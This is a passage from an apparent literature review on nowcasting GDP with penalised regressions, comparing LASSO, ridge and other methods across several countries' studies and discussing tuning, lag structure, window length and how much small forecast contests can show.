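Gray and colleagues conclude that the signal in the liaison data is sparse. The LASSO selected only seven of the predictors in more than half of its nowcasts, and never selected about 40 percent of them. The forecast errors offer limited support for this conclusion, since the LASSO's error was 0.009 points lower than ridge's across 20 quarters but 0.001 points higher across all 39.

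The comparison may also have been unfair to ridge. Gray and colleagues searched for λ between 0 and 7, and the best value for ridge in the last nowcast was 6.9, close to the upper limit. Their published formula adds the penalty to the undivided RSS. On that scale, the range of λ in which De Mol and colleagues found good ridge forecasts would be 24 to 480 for 48 predictors. If the software used the same scale, the search excluded the penalties most likely to suit ridge.

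### Why ridge and LASSO change places

Kant and colleagues tried ridge on the Dutch data, found it less accurate than the LASSO and left it out of their results. But on US data, Babii and colleagues found that the error was 7 to 10 percent lower for ridge than for the LASSO. The two studies differ in at least four ways that could affect the ranking.

The US and Dutch results may differ partly because of how the lags were laid out. The US regressions had 12 separately estimated monthly lags for each macroeconomic series, so the LASSO, unlike ridge, could drop an indicator whose influence was spread over many months. The Dutch panel appears to have had about three monthly columns per series, so this would have been less of a problem there.

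Window length may also matter. The US study always used the latest 60 quarters, while the Dutch sample grew from 24 quarters to about 130. A longer history helps the LASSO by making a moderate signal easier to distinguish from noise. However, the Dutch sample was shorter than 60 quarters until about 2001, so window length can explain a LASSO advantage only in the later part of the test.

Whether the mix of predictors should have favoured ridge or the LASSO is less clear. Nearly two thirds of the US series measured newspaper attention to various topics. If most of these series were irrelevant, they should have hurt ridge more than the LASSO, but the reverse happened. If many had a weak but real signal, they would have favoured ridge.

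The fourth difference is tuning. Babii and colleagues held out blocks of adjacent quarters, while Kant and colleagues say only that they used cross-validation within each estimation sample. They also published no errors for ridge, so the margin by which it lost is unknown.

Comparisons within a single study can isolate some of these causes. In the Australian data, ridge did slightly better than the LASSO with four predictors and worse with 48, over the same quarters and with the same tuning procedure. The predictor set alone can therefore reverse the ranking, although the differences were small. In Singapore, the ranking reversed when the pandemic began, with the same predictors and procedure.

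There is less evidence on lags and windows. Babii and colleagues simulated different lag layouts, and Jokubaitis and colleagues compared expanding and rolling windows, but both studies tested the LASSO and not ridge. Separating these causes would require running the LASSO and ridge on one dataset with three and with 12 lags, with short and long windows, and with the same folds throughout.

Other studies also disagree about which models perform best. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn note that Zhang, Ni and Xu ranked ridge, the LASSO and the elastic net above the traditional models for Chinese GDP. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn found that the factor model came first in their own test for China. For Türkiye, an earlier comparison had favoured the random forest over the elastic net, and they attribute their different result to changes in the indicators and sample length. Attolico (2025),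 in *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, reviews this literature and concludes that no class of models dominates, and that a model's robustness depends mainly on the design of the experiment and on whether it respects chronological order.

### How much a contest can show

Most of the differences in these comparisons are small relative to their uncertainty. If the typical gap between two forecasts is half the noise standard deviation σ, the approximation used earlier to compare two penalties gives the difference in mean squared error a standard error of 0.2σ² over 25 test quarters. This is equivalent to about 10 percent of the RMSFE, so one method would need an RMSFE about 20 percent lower than another's to be clearly better. With the 108 Dutch quarters, it would need one about 10 percent lower, which is still far more than the gap between the LASSO and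 the factor model.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that errors are about equally large in every quarter. When 4 or 12 quarters supply most of the squared error, the effective size of the test is closer to 4 or 12. Adding countries helps less than it seems, since the pandemic hit all six countries in the IMF comparison at about the same time. Reporting crisis and calm quarters separately, as both Attolico and Kant et al. do, would be more informative, though each part then has fewer observations.

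Comparing many methods adds another source of luck. The IMF comparison covered 22 methods in each country, including four averages of machine learning forecasts. If all were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner would typically look almost two standard errors better than it was. Their errors are correlated, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. A method that ranks near the top in many settings, as the bridge equation and the elastic net did, is therefore a safer choice than one that ranks first in only one.

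Data quality affects the size of the errors and possibly the ranking. Like Kant and colleagues, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn used revised GDP, but they also assumed that every indicator for the quarter was available by the quarter's end. That assumption removes the ragged edge, where the dynamic factor model should have its greatest advantage.

The size of a reported gain depends mostly on the benchmark. Outside the pandemic, the LASSO's error in Singapore was 63 percent lower than that of a random walk, which predicts that growth will repeat last quarter's figure. It was 44 percent lower than that of an autoregression and 30 percent lower than that of OLS on principal components. Attolico did not run OLS on all 63 predictors, although the first sample, at 108 quarters, was long enough. The OLS formula suggests that such a regression would have an RMSFE about 56 percent above the noise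 level.

In the Australian study, the LASSO's advantage varied widely with the model it was compared against. Before 2020, the error of the LASSO on all 48 predictors was 98 percent lower than that of OLS on the same predictors, 38 percent lower than that of the bank's four-predictor OLS model, and 5 percent lower than that of ridge on those four predictors.
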